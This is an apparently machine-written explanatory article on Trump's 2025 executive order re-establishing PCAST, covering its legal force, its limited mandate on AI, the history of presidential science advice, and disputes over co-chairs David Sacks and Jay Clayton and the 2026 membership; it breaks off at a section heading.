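# Trump's executive order re-establishing the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, and its mandate on AI

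## What the council is and when it was re-established

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) is a panel, mostly of people from outside government, that advises the president of the United States on science, technology, education and innovation policy but has no power to make decisions. Donald Trump re-established it through Executive Order 14177 ("the 2025 order"), which he signed on 23 January 2025, three days after he returned to office. He named its first 13 members from outside the federal government on 25 March 2026.

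The order, published in the Federal Register as *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025), is less than three pages long. It creates a council of at most 24 members to advise the president and makes the Department of Energy responsible for funding and support. It also revokes the order that had been the legal basis for Joe Biden's PCAST since 2021. The council is therefore legally a new body, although its name and general role date back to 1990.

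PCAST is easy to confuse with two other science bodies. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Congress created in 1976 and Michael Kratsios now directs, is the White House's science policy staff. The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) consists of government officials. It coordinates science policy among federal agencies and may ask PCAST for an outside view. The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972 sets rules on openness and balance for bodies that advise the executive branch.

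### Why some reports date the council to 2026

Trump re-established PCAST by executive order on 23 January 2025 and appointed members on Wednesday, 25 March 2026. Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council* mistakenly reported that he had established the council by executive order that Wednesday. It also treated the co-chair's position as a new role for Sacks, but the 2025 order had already made whoever held his post, White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, a co-chair.

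Trump issued the order re-establishing the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) on 23 January 2025, according to Harvey's *Trump signals AI focus for science advisory council* (2025), published the next day. A White House fact sheet from the same month, *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025), announced the council, its limit of 24 members and its two co-chairs. The Federal Register printed the order on 31 January, so a citation may also carry that date, but the order's legal date is the day it was signed.

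The mistake about the order's date probably began with the announcement of the members. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) mentioned that an executive order had established the council but gave neither its number nor its date, so a reporter on a deadline could easily confuse the order with the appointments. Rock-Torcivia's *Billionaires, chip makers and one physicist* (2026) came closer, placing the order "in January", but it gave no year, and a reader at the end of March 2026 would naturally assume January 2026. Other accounts were correct. NTD's *Trump Appoints Major Tech Leaders to White House Council* gave the full date, and the American Educational Research Association's *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council* (2026) dated the order to January 2025. The order was also easy to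 forget, because it had produced no outside members for more than a year.

The error leads to the wrong end date for the council. Under section 5 of the order, the council was to end after two years, on 23 January 2027, unless the president extended it. Counting from March 2026 gives March 2028 instead. The error also obscures the order of events. Fox Business lists the administration's later steps on AI, including a July 2025 action plan with more than 90 policy initiatives and a December 2025 order aimed at state AI rules. The PCAST order dates from the administration's first week, so anything it contains about AI cannot be a response to either.

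### Whether a later order has amended it

No later order appears to have changed the council's mandate. The Federal Register's editors keep a note of what each executive order revokes and how later orders affect it. In August 2026, their note on this order, in the Federal Register (2025), listed the revocation of Biden's order and one continuation, but no amendment. The White House web page *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026), dated 26 October 2026, still gave Executive Order 14177 as the council's founding order.

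Trump extended the council's term on 29 September 2025 by signing Executive Order 14354, printed in the Federal Register as *Continuance of Certain Federal Advisory Committees* (2025). The order continues 22 committees until 30 September 2027 and lists PCAST as item (u), giving it about eight more months. Yachnin (2025), in *National monument advisory panels renewed*, covered the order mainly as news about public lands. The order kept the Secretary of Energy in charge of the president's duties under FACA, as the order re-establishing the council had done, and did not change the council's membership or functions. The council had no outside members at the time.

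Trump has made no change to the 2025 order comparable to George W. Bush's amendment of his own PCAST order on 29 September 2005. Bush's amendment enlarged the council and also made it his advisory body on information technology. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *President Appoints 14 New Members to PCAST* (2006) reports that he appointed fourteen people five months later, bringing the membership to 38.

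On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". The new term covers whatever US law already defines as AI, and Kratsios had 60 days to draft a definition for Congress (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). White House papers on the council from that autumn onward may therefore use "SI" for what the 2025 order calls "AI".

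### What an executive order can and cannot do

An executive order is a directive from the president that requires executive-branch officials to take or stop some action on policy or management, according to Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission*, an entry on a different Trump order. Each order has a number, cites the authority on which the president acts, and appears in the Federal Register. According to the American Presidency Project, an archive of presidential documents at the University of California, Santa Barbara, an executive order has the force of law.

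The 2025 order has limited legal force. Section 4 requires the heads of departments and agencies to give PCAST scientific and technological information when the co-chairs ask for it, but only "to the extent permitted by law". The Department of Energy must fund the council, but only with money Congress has already appropriated. A president can direct existing funds within the terms Congress has set but cannot appropriate new money. The order also doesn't bind anyone outside government. The council must seek ideas from companies, universities, states, tribes and foundations, but they don't have to respond. Under Section 7, the order creates no right that any party can enforce against the United States, so a researcher who thinks the council ignored a whole discipline cannot sue over the order's promise of "diverse perspectives".

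Trump cited the Constitution and the laws of the United States in general as his authority for re-establishing PCAST. He named no statute that calls for the council because Congress has never passed one, so it exists only by presidential order. Section 3 also assigns PCAST two advisory roles, on computing and nanotechnology, that Congress created without specifying who would fill them. PCAST serves as the President's Innovation and Technology Advisory Committee under the High-Performance Computing Act of 1991, and as the National Nanotechnology Advisory Panel under the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act.

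PCAST has to be re-established repeatedly because presidents create it by executive order, and a later president can revoke that order. Section 6 of the 2025 order ended Biden's council this way. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *Trump Administration Executive Order Reestablishes the President’s Council of Advisors*, published when Trump set up his first council in 2019, states that each administration establishes or re-establishes PCAST at its own discretion. Nobody could have compelled Trump to appoint a council sooner, and the president had no working PCAST for more than 33 months, which the American Institute of Physics counted from the last meeting of Barack Obama's council in January 2017 to the announcement of Trump's first.

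An advisory council meets, gathers information and makes recommendations. It cannot issue a regulation, award a grant, or block a product or a policy, and the president may disregard its recommendations. John F. Kennedy did so when his science advisers, citing the cost, advised against landing people on the Moon. A council has influence only if the president, or someone close to the president, wants to hear from it. The history of the councils before 1990 is largely about how much access they had to the president.

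### Presidential science advice before 1990

When the White House announced the new members in March 2026, Kratsios wrote in a post quoted by NTD that PCAST was "rooted in the tradition FDR began in 1933". He meant Franklin D. Roosevelt's Science Advisory Board. "Tradition" is a fair word, because the practice has recurred with long interruptions and no single institution has survived throughout.

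Harry Truman revived the practice in 1951 by creating a Science Advisory Committee inside the Office of Defense Mobilization. Dwight Eisenhower moved it into the White House in response to the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite. On 21 November 1957, seven weeks after the launch, it became the President's Science Advisory Committee, headed by James Killian. About half of its panels' studies dealt with how science could serve national security, but the committee also studied other subjects. In 1965, its panel on environmental pollution reported on sewage, lead and carbon dioxide in the atmosphere.

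Richard Nixon abolished the committee in 1973, shortly after his re-election. He had come to feel that it was not supporting his programme, and one of its members had publicly opposed supersonic passenger aircraft, which the administration wanted to fund. The White House then had to rely for scientific guidance on federal agencies, which had their own budgets and programmes to defend. Congress partly filled the gap in 1976 by creating OSTP, which gave the president a science staff with a basis in statute but did not bring back a standing panel of outside advisers.

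A smaller panel of this kind returned under Ronald Reagan, when his science adviser, George Keyworth, set up the White House Science Council. Its outside scientists reported to Keyworth, who decided how much of their advice to pass on.

George H. W. Bush created the first body named PCAST on 19 January 1990 with Executive Order 12700. Two weeks later, his White House introduced the members and called PCAST the first presidential science advisory group "in many years to report directly to the President" (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990). The twelve members besides the chairman included the Nobel laureates Norman Borlaug, an agronomist, and Daniel Nathans, a molecular biologist; the presidents of Princeton and Lehigh universities; research executives from AT&T Bell Laboratories and Ford; and David Packard, co-founder of Hewlett-Packard.

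Because the council reported directly to the president, its outside members' advice went to him as the council's own. A science adviser who disagreed could still argue against it, but could no longer treat it as material for his own use. It is harder to judge how much this changed in practice, because the science adviser remained involved. Bush's chairman, the Yale physicist D. Allan Bromley, was both Assistant to the President for Science and Technology and director of OSTP, and had sat on Reagan's council throughout that administration. Under the 2025 order, the council likewise advises the president but also answers requests from its two co-chairs, who are White House officials.

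## What the order asks of the council on AI and technological leadership

The 2025 order mentions artificial intelligence three times, but never in section 3, which sets out what the council must do. Section 1, the purpose clause, lists AI among the technologies Trump considered transformative. The other two mentions are in section 2, in the title of the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, the White House official who co-chairs the council.

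Journalists nonetheless described the council as an AI body from its first day. Harvey reported that Trump had signalled an "AI focus" and that climate and environmental science would "take a back seat". She based this on his choice of co-chairs rather than on the duties in the order, which give her description less support. The order neither includes nor excludes climate.

### The purpose clause

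In the first paragraph of section 1, Trump recalled Edison's light bulb, the Wright brothers' aircraft and Neil Armstrong's Moon landing, then described a new frontier of "transformative technologies such as artificial intelligence, quantum computing, and advanced biotechnology". He argued that breakthroughs in these fields could change the global balance of power and create new industries, and that foreign competitors were racing to exploit them. He said national security therefore required the United States to achieve and keep "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". He called for achieving this through entrepreneurs, private-sector creativity and stronger research institutions.

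The words "such as" make the three technologies examples. AI comes first, but the clause does not rank it above the other two. "Dominance" is a more ambitious aim than the "leadership" Trump called for at the end of the section. A country can lead with a rival close behind it, but its dominance is unchallenged only if no rival is close enough to compete. The clause gives no measure of dominance and no date for reaching it, so the council could not easily report whether the country was making progress toward it.

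In the second paragraph, Trump wrote that "ideological dogmas" had appeared across science, medicine and technology, and that they put group identity above individual achievement, enforced conformity and brought politics into the scientific method. He blamed them for a loss of public trust, weaker research and a decline in America's competitive edge, but he named no institution, programme or study as an example. The complaint about competitiveness connects this paragraph with the first, because if dogma slows American research, removing it becomes part of competing with other countries. However, no later section tells the council to investigate dogma or recommend a remedy.

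The purpose clause ends with the council's overall aim, which is to unite "the brightest minds from academia, industry, and government" and chart a path to American leadership in science and technology as a whole.

### What legal weight a purpose clause has

Courts deciding how far an executive order reaches start with its text, according to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a Congressional Research Service introduction. Section 1 of the 2025 order contains reasons and hopes but no instruction to any official, so the council would not violate that section if it never discussed quantum computing.

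A purpose clause may help a reader interpret an unclear duty, but it is of little use here because the duties in section 3 are broad but not especially unclear. No later clause refers back to section 1 either, so the council is not required to pursue dominance in the way it is required to meet regularly.

Courts can treat an order's purpose clause as evidence of the president's motive. In March 2025, Trump signed an order against the law firm Jenner & Block. Its first section set out his complaints about the firm's cases, its unpaid legal work and a former partner. Four more sections directed action on security clearances, government contracts, discrimination law, and access to federal buildings and jobs. In *Jenner & Block LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2025), Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia took the first section as Trump's own explanation for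 choosing the firm. Bates concluded that the order punished speech protected by the First Amendment, and he stopped the government from carrying it out.

The opening complaints were harder to address because they did not direct anyone to do anything. According to the ABA Journal, the final ruling did not affect them. But Bates had issued a temporary order at the start of the case that barred the government from using those statements to punish the firm, its clients or its employees. Other judges on the same court struck down similar orders against three more firms, and the government appealed. The appeals court heard arguments in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders*.

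The PCAST order doesn't punish anyone, so a court is unlikely to examine the motives behind it. Its purpose clause is more likely to have an informal effect. The co-chairs can cite it when they choose what the council should study, and members can use it to see what the president hoped to hear about.

### The duty to advise and the duty to inform

Section 3(a) requires the council to advise the president on "science, technology, education, and innovation policy". The council must also give him the scientific and technical information that policymakers need on the economy, the American worker, national and homeland security, "and other topics".

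The order ties the council's duty to inform to a list of subjects, but it sets no such limit on the duty to advise. Summaries sometimes merge the two duties. The Economic Policy Institute's *Rechartering the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* described a single duty to make recommendations on science, technology, education and innovation policy that relates to the economy, the worker and security. On that reading, the council could advise on basic astronomy only by connecting it with one of those subjects. The difference is small in practice, because the order's list includes "other topics", which could cover almost anything.

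AI fits within both duties. The council could advise on how schools should teach with AI, which is education policy, or supply information on how AI is changing office work, which concerns the American worker. Vaccines, fusion power and the training of physics teachers fit just as well, so the order allows the council to spend anywhere from none to all of its time on AI.

Officials' requests largely determine what the council studies. Section 3(b) requires it to respond to requests from the president or the co-chairs, and section 3(c) requires it to give the NSTC outside advice when the NSTC asks. Neither provision limits the subject of a request, so officials could ask for a report on the risks of AI, for example, without any change to the order.

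Section 3(a) also does not require the council to assess whether America leads the world in any technology, though technological leadership is the main theme of the purpose clause. Duties of that kind come from two older laws, which section 3(b) incorporates by reference.

### The computing committee under the 1991 Act

The High-Performance Computing Act of 1991 requires the president to establish an outside committee to review federal computing research, and the 2025 order makes PCAST that committee. Under the law as amended, in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, the committee reviews the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Program, through which federal agencies coordinate their computing research. The participating agencies include the National Science Foundation, NASA and the Departments of Defense and Energy.

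The committee must give the director of OSTP an independent assessment of five things:

- how much progress agencies have made in carrying out the programme
- whether the programme needs revision
- whether the balance among its parts, including their funding, is right
- whether the research is helping the United States keep its lead in networking and information technology
- any other issue the director identifies

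It must also periodically evaluate the programme's funding, management and coordination, and report its findings and recommendations to the House and Senate committees that handle science at least once every three fiscal years. The interval was two fiscal years until Congress amended the law in January 2017.

The fourth item makes part of Trump's purpose clause a duty of the council, although Congress wrote the item long before he took office. The duty is narrower than his aim, because the council has to judge only whether one federal research programme is helping to preserve a lead. Evidence about grants, laboratories and computers can help answer that question.

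This law does not list AI among the programme's sixteen tasks, but several are relevant to it. The programme must support research on "high-end computing", which the law defines as the most advanced systems, combining "massive computational capability and large-scale data analytics". Developers of large AI models need both, because training a model involves running an enormous number of calculations over a very large collection of data. The programme must also give researchers across the country continuing access to some of the world's most advanced computers. A council that reviewed this task properly would have to ask whether university scientists can get enough computing power to study AI, or whether only large companies can. Other tasks cover big data, cybersecurity, and how people interact with computers.

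The committee's advice on federal computing research also has more formal consequences than most of what PCAST produces. The president can ignore a PCAST report on biotechnology, for example, without explaining why. Officials can reject the committee's recommendations on computing research, but they must consider them when they revise the programme, and an annual report to Congress must analyse how far the programme has adopted them. Agency heads must also ask for the committee's advice when they write their strategic plans, and then send it the finished plans.

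PCAST is a slightly awkward fit for this role. The law calls for members from outside the federal government, including people from the library community. *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) lists 13 outside members, none of whom came from a library. A 2017 amendment also requires each chair of the committee to meet the qualifications for membership. If being outside the federal government is one of those qualifications, PCAST's co-chairs, who are White House officials, do not appear to meet it. The same amendment states that a chair "may be a member" of PCAST, which suggests that Congress had in mind a separate committee with some overlap. Bill Clinton had set up such a committee in 1997, with up to 30 members and its own support from the Department of Defense.

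### The nanotechnology panel under the 2003 Act

Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials and devices at the scale of atoms and molecules. The 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003 set up a federal nanotechnology programme and directed the president to "establish or designate" a panel to advise on it. This role fits PCAST better than the computing one because the word "designate" expressly allows the president to give the work to an existing body. The U.S. Code also requires the panel's members to come mainly from universities and industry, but sets no requirement for its chairs.

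The nanotechnology panel must assess seven matters. Several resemble those in the computing law, including the programme's progress, its balance and funding, and whether its goals are helping to maintain American leadership in the field. The panel must also follow trends in the science and judge how well officials manage the programme. Finally, it must assess whether the programme deals adequately with "societal, ethical, legal, environmental, and workforce concerns", a matter that is not on the list for computing. The council therefore has no explicit duty to consider the ethics of AI research, as it does for federal nanotechnology research.

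The panel must report every four years to the president and to the House and Senate science committees. Until 2017, it had to report to the president at least once every two fiscal years.

Nanotechnology is much less closely connected to AI than computing research is. Congress did consider the connection in 2003, when it ordered a one-time study of whether nanotechnology needed standards or safeguards. Its possible subjects included self-replicating machines, the enhancement of human intelligence and the use of nanotechnology in developing AI. But Congress assigned the study to the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, not to the advisory panel.

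Both laws exempt these advisory bodies from the rule that a federal advisory committee lapses after two years unless renewed. PCAST has no such exemption. If a president let PCAST expire, the computing and nanotechnology laws would still require him to find or create another body to advise on those two subjects.

### The separate order on AI and who wrote the AI Action Plan

On the day he re-established PCAST, Trump signed another order that was entirely about AI. Executive Order 14179, which appears as the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), called for an action plan within 180 days, a deadline that fell on 22 July 2025. It gave the job of developing the plan to three White House officials:

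- the national security adviser
- the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto
- the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology (APST)

The three officials had to coordinate with the president's advisers on economic and domestic policy, the head of the White House budget office, and the heads of any agencies that the assistant to the president for science and technology and the national security adviser considered relevant. The order does not mention PCAST, and the officials did not have to consult it. The council could have contributed little anyway, because it had no outside members when the plan was due.

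The same three officials also had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's 2023 order on safe and trustworthy AI, which Trump had revoked. They were to identify actions that conflicted with the new policy or obstructed it, and agencies were to suspend, revise or cancel those actions, or propose doing so. The budget office had 60 days to rewrite two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. These tasks required authority over agencies, which an advisory council does not have.

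In the PCAST order's purpose clause, Trump called for dominance across technology, but he did not require anyone to act on that goal. He went further in the AI order, where he followed the purpose clause with a section declaring it "the policy of the United States to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He then required the action plan to achieve that policy and told officials to look for agency actions inconsistent with it, which made AI dominance a standard they had to apply.

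The two orders do have people in common. The APST and the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, who co-chair PCAST and can set its agenda, were also two of the three people given the task of writing the president's AI plan. This overlap is the strongest support for calling the council AI-centred. Harvey also reported that the council's executive director would be Lynne Parker, the founding director of the White House's National AI Initiative Office.

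The council's leadership is still weaker evidence of a focus on AI than a duty would be. The APST's post covers all of science and technology, and the order gives the APST the same rank on the council as the AI adviser. The AI adviser may also use a general council to hear about subjects outside his own office's work. The argument from job titles would also make PCAST a cryptocurrency council, which Harvey's report did suggest, but Section 3 mentions neither cryptocurrency nor AI.

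### How officials have described the remit since

In its January 2025 fact sheet, the White House first restated the council's task, which was to "spearhead American innovation and competitiveness in critical and emerging technologies". This phrase does not appear in the order. The White House mentioned AI in the fact sheet only in a co-chair's title and in a list of achievements from Trump's first term, such as the American AI Initiative and the National AI Research Resource, a project to give researchers access to computing power and data.

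The fact sheet also went further than the order by promising that the council would "champion bold investments in innovation" and the removal of bureaucratic barriers. Section 3 requires the council to give advice and information but does not prescribe its conclusions. The fact sheet announced some of those conclusions in advance, although it also promised "evidence-based recommendations". Council members who found a particular regulation useful or a particular investment wasteful would still be doing what section 3 requires, even though that is not what the fact sheet advertised.

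When Trump named the first outside members in March 2026, officials put more emphasis on workers. OSTP announced in a press release, quoted by Fortune (2026), that the council would focus on the "opportunities and challenges that emerging technologies present to the American workforce". The release also referred more generally to "strengthening American leadership in science and technology". The January 2025 fact sheet had barely mentioned workers, and referred to workforce development only as a priority of first-term programmes. The new focus still had a basis in the order, because section 3(a) names the American worker as a subject on which the council must supply information.

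The two co-chairs described the council differently that week. According to Scientific American (2026), Kratsios wrote that it would address what emerging technologies mean for "the American worker" and how the country could continue to lead. Taylor reported that Sacks wrote that its recommendations would ensure "that America leads—and wins—in artificial intelligence" and other advanced technologies. Both descriptions fit section 3 and match the co-chairs' jobs, but they could lead to different studies. A council following Kratsios might examine which workers are losing jobs to AI and how to retrain them, while one following Sacks might examine chips, electricity and competition with China.

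News reports were closer to Sacks's version. Reuters said in The Financial Express' *Trump names Nvidia, Meta CEOs to science and tech council* (2026) that the council would "weigh in on AI policy and other issues". That was a reasonable prediction, since the new members included the heads of Meta and Nvidia. Taylor more carefully compared the new council with Biden's, whose 2021 announcement advertised expertise ranging from astrophysics and agriculture to social science and cybersecurity. He judged that the new membership appeared more narrowly focused on developing technology. That focus is still broader than AI, since the members also included the heads of a nuclear power company and a fusion company.

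None of these statements changed the council's legal duties. They are better evidence of what the co-chairs meant to ask for, and the only point they share is that the council should focus on emerging technologies.

### The AI committee that Congress created

Congress created an advisory committee on AI that is separate from PCAST. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 required the Secretary of Commerce to set up the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee to advise the president and the National AI Initiative Office. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, manages the committee.

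According to NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, the law directs the committee to make recommendations on America's competitiveness in AI, the state of the science, the AI workforce, and the funding and management of the government's AI programme. It must also consider accountability, legal rights, and whether that programme deals adequately with societal issues. A subcommittee covers the use of AI in law enforcement. PCAST could study any of these subjects, but the 2025 order does not require it to.

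In January 2025, at about the time Trump was re-establishing PCAST, the committee's members voted for a draft list of ten AI priorities for the new president, FedScoop reported. They presented the list as a way to advance American leadership and competitiveness.

By mid-2026, the committee still existed in law but showed little sign of activity. NIST's page, updated on 22 July 2026, listed no scheduled meetings. NIST was still accepting nominations, but people had to email to find out who the current members were. It had also added that members might have to give recommendations on subjects from Trump's AI Action Plan, including AI infrastructure and diplomacy, so the administration had at least considered a use for the committee.

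The AI committee's future depends partly on Congress. In January 2026, a House subcommittee held a hearing on the AI Action Plan with Kratsios as the witness. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) stated that the hearing would inform its work on reauthorising the 2020 Act. When reauthorising the Act, Congress could keep the AI committee as it is, change its duties or abolish it. None of these options would change PCAST's remit, but the White House would have more reason to take its AI questions to PCAST if the AI committee remained inactive.

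## Who leads the council and who sits on it

Because section 3 of the 2025 order leaves the council's subjects so open, its chairs and members have a large say in how much of its time goes to AI. Section 2, as it appears in the Federal Register, contains the rules for choosing them:

- The council has at most 24 members.
- The APST and the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto are members because of the offices they hold, and they serve as co-chairs.
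- An APST who also directs OSTP may add the US Chief Technology Officer, a senior White House technology official.
- The president appoints all other members from outside the federal government.
- The co-chairs may pick up to two vice chairs from among these non-Federal members.

Kratsios is both APST and director of OSTP, so he may fill the optional seat. The non-Federal members must be "distinguished" and have "diverse perspectives and expertise in science, technology, education, and innovation". The order does not define diversity or reserve seats for any discipline, for universities or for companies. It sets no fixed term for members, who are unpaid but may claim travel expenses.

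The two co-chairs and the 13 people Trump appointed in March 2026 filled 15 of the 24 seats, leaving nine. *Trump staffs science and technology panel with non-scientists* gives the same number. Kenny Evans, a science policy specialist at Rice University, said in Scientific American's *Trump’s new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires* that Trump could name as many as 11 more. That figure subtracts only the 13 appointees from 24, but the order also counts the co-chairs as members.

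### How Sacks came to leave the AI office

In December 2024, President-elect Trump picked David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former PayPal executive, to lead PCAST and to fill a new role on AI and cryptocurrency policy (McKenzie, 2024, *Tech VC to be Trump's PCAST Chair, AI and Crypto 'Czar'*). The order tied the two jobs together the following month, which caused no difficulty while Sacks held both. A letter dated 19 February from the Office of Representative Foushee (2026) listed him as Special Advisor for AI and Crypto and greeted him as "Chairman Sacks".

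His White House position was temporary, however. Sacks was a special government employee, a category for people who do limited work for the government and may keep a private job. The law allows them to work 130 days in any 365-day period. Any day on which they receive pay or do more than trivial work counts, according to a letter to Sacks that the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) released. They also have looser ethics rules than regular employees. For example, a private company may pay them for time they spend working for the government.

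Sacks had written that he wanted to split his time equally between Washington and Silicon Valley, according to a letter to federal ethics officials on the Senate Banking Committee's website. A year has about 260 working days, so he would have spent about 130 days in Washington, which would have used up his whole allowance even if he did no government work in California. On 17 September 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren, Representative Melanie Stansbury and six colleagues opened an inquiry into whether he had exceeded the limit (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren, Stansbury, Members of Congress Launch Investigation*, 2025).

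Reports on Sacks's departure conflict, mainly because they appeared within a day of each other. The White House announced the council's members on 25 March 2026. Its release still described Sacks as special adviser, according to PYMNTS's *Trump Appoints 13 Tech Leaders to Emerging Technologies Advisory Committee*. A senior adviser to the president told Fox Business that Sacks would keep the post and "will always be" Trump's AI and crypto czar.

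On Thursday, Sacks told Bloomberg Television that his time as a special government employee was over, and Reuters reported that he was stepping down as AI and crypto czar. A Verge article, carried by the Institute for Family Studies as *David Sacks is no longer the White House AI and Crypto Czar* (2026), concluded that he was no longer a special government employee and "therefore" no longer Special Advisor. An administration official then confirmed to The Daily Signal that he had left the post and said he had not served his 130 days consecutively.

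The evidence that Sacks left the czar role is much stronger. He was describing his own job, an official backed him up, and both spoke after the unnamed adviser. The adviser's "always" also sounds more like a compliment than a statement about employment. Some later accounts kept the old title. *White House Announces New Members of President's Council on Science and Technology* (Zeitzer, 2026) used it on 9 April, though in a sentence explaining what the order provides. Also in April, AERA wrote that Sacks had "most recently served" as czar, and by late May news reports were calling him the former czar.

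The 130-day limit explains why Sacks had to stop work in March, but not why he gave up the office. The limit applies to any 365-day period, so his days from early 2025 had already stopped counting, and he could have paused and returned as more dropped out. He presented the change as a promotion of sorts, telling Bloomberg that as co-chair he could make recommendations on "not just AI but an expanded range of technology topics". TechCrunch's *David Sacks is done as AI czar* (2026) judged that he would be much further from the centre of power. This seems right, because a Special Advisor works inside the White House on policy while it is being made. Sacks said his new role was to advise the president and the White House, not to coordinate federal agencies.

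### The legal basis for his staying as co-chair

Section 2(c) of the order gives the second chair to "the Special Advisor for AI & Crypto". It does not name Sacks or provide for a former Special Advisor to stay on. Read literally, the order ended his right to the chair when he left that office.

Sacks's membership is easier to justify than a role as co-chair, because as a private citizen he qualifies for one of the non-Federal seats, which the president fills. The order allows a non-Federal member to serve as vice chair, but it doesn't provide for a non-Federal co-chair.

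Sacks's position therefore most plausibly rests on Trump's own decision to keep him. Congress has never fixed who chairs PCAST, and a president can generally depart from a rule he made himself. An amendment would have been the tidy way to do so, but Trump does not appear to have made one. The announcement of 25 March shows that Trump wanted Sacks as co-chair. It is weaker evidence that Sacks can legally remain co-chair without his old title, because the White House was still using that title that day and had no need to explain what would happen when he lost it.

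The answer matters little in practice, because outsiders cannot sue to enforce the order and the council can give advice whoever leads it. The co-chairs have some powers, such as requesting studies and asking agencies for information, so an agency that disliked a request from Sacks could question his authority to make it. Kratsios could then make the same request. The change may have made the council a slightly better fit for its computing role under the 1991 Act, which may require chairs from outside the federal government.

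### Whether Jay Clayton has a claim to the seat

The newsletter Wyde, covering Sacks's departure in March, reported that the White House did not plan to replace him as czar. But on 4 October 2026, Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force on AI, as *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (Duster, 2026) reported. Clayton was already director of national intelligence, the official who oversees the US intelligence agencies. Before Trump chose him, CBS News' *Trump likely to pick Jay Clayton for AI czar, sources say* reported that the administration had discussed letting him keep that job.

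Clayton's claim depends on his formal title. If Trump made him Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, section 2 of the order automatically makes him a member and co-chair. The order provides for only two co-chairs, and Kratsios is the other, so Sacks could remain co-chair only through an exception that the order doesn't contain.

"AI czar" is an informal name that doesn't appear in the order. The best argument that Clayton co-chairs PCAST comes from the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the order, which stated that the "White House A.I. and Crypto Czar" would co-chair the council. Officials were evidently using "czar" and "Special Advisor" for the same post in January 2025. But that post was created for Sacks, and the fact sheet cannot show that Trump gave it to someone else 20 months later. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) described Clayton's new job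 as leading a task force, which is different from holding the Special Advisor's office.

Without the title of Special Advisor, Clayton has no claim to that seat. As a federal official, he could not take a non-Federal seat either, and the only other government seat is for the Chief Technology Officer. Read literally, the order then leaves the Special Advisor's seat empty, and Sacks holds one of the non-Federal seats.

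### The 13 members Trump appointed in March 2026

Most of the 13 appointees lead or have led technology companies. The table gives their main fields and their positions when Trump appointed them, based on the lists in PYMNTS, ExecutiveGov and Taylor.

| Member | Field | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang | AI chips | Chief executive of Nvidia |
| Lisa Su | Computer chips | Chief executive of AMD |
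| Michael Dell | Computers and servers | Chief executive of Dell Technologies |
| Larry Ellison | Software and cloud computing | Executive chairman of Oracle |
| Safra Catz | Software and cloud computing | Executive vice chair of Oracle |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Social media and AI | Chief executive of Meta |
| Sergey Brin | Internet search and AI | Co-founder of Google |
| Marc Andreessen | Venture capital | General partner at Andreessen Horowitz |
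| Fred Ehrsam | Cryptocurrency and neurotechnology | Co-founder and director of Coinbase; chief executive of a neurotechnology start-up |
| David Friedberg | Agricultural technology | Chief executive of Ohalo Genetics and The Production Board |
| Jacob DeWitte | Nuclear fission | Chief executive of Oklo |
| Bob Mumgaard | Nuclear fusion | Chief executive of Commonwealth Fusion Systems |
| John Martinis | Quantum physics | Professor emeritus at the University of California, Santa Barbara |

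By these titles, eight of the 13 were sitting chief executives. Oracle had two seats. Goldman (2026) pointed out in *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council* that Catz and Su were the only women, and that the council began without Elon Musk, anyone from Microsoft, or Sam Altman, the head of ChatGPT maker OpenAI.

Martinis, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physics, is the only university researcher on the council, but Scientific American reported that three of the chief executives have doctorates from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Su's is in electrical engineering, DeWitte's in nuclear engineering and Mumgaard's in applied plasma physics. Headlines about a panel with "just one scientist" are therefore a little unfair. Laura Greene, a physicist who sat on Biden's council, called Martinis and Su "outstanding, both in science and technology".

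The council covers some fields much better than others. Trump's purpose clause names AI, quantum computing and biotechnology. At least half a dozen members have companies that build AI or sell the hardware for it, and a Nobel laureate works on quantum computing. Biotechnology is much less well represented. Vaughan Cooper, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Pittsburgh, complained that there was "not a single biologist", and said this left the country badly prepared for an age of biotechnology. Friedberg's company breeds crops through genetic modification, but no member is a research biologist or a physician. The order also asks for expertise in education, but no member came from a school system or was running a university.

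### Pam Bondi's appointment

On 27 May 2026, Trump added Pam Bondi to the council, after firing her as attorney general in early April. According to UPI's *Bondi named to Trump's AI committee; diagnosed with cancer* (2026), she was to focus on national infrastructure and coordinate between government officials and the council's technology executives. Vice President JD Vance said he was thrilled she would stay involved in the administration's work.

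Sacks explained the choice of Bondi in a post quoted in MLex's *Former US AI czar welcomes Pam Bondi to presidential tech council* (2026). He wrote that winning the AI race required "clearing bureaucratic hurdles thrown up by state legislatures", and he thought nobody was better placed than Bondi to advise on legal barriers.

Bondi met the requirement to come from outside the federal government because she had already lost her federal job. Her background as a lawyer and politician fits the order's list of expertise less naturally. A council that studies technology policy can use a lawyer, but Sacks was describing someone who would help remove state rules rather than help the council evaluate them.

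### How the membership compares with earlier councils
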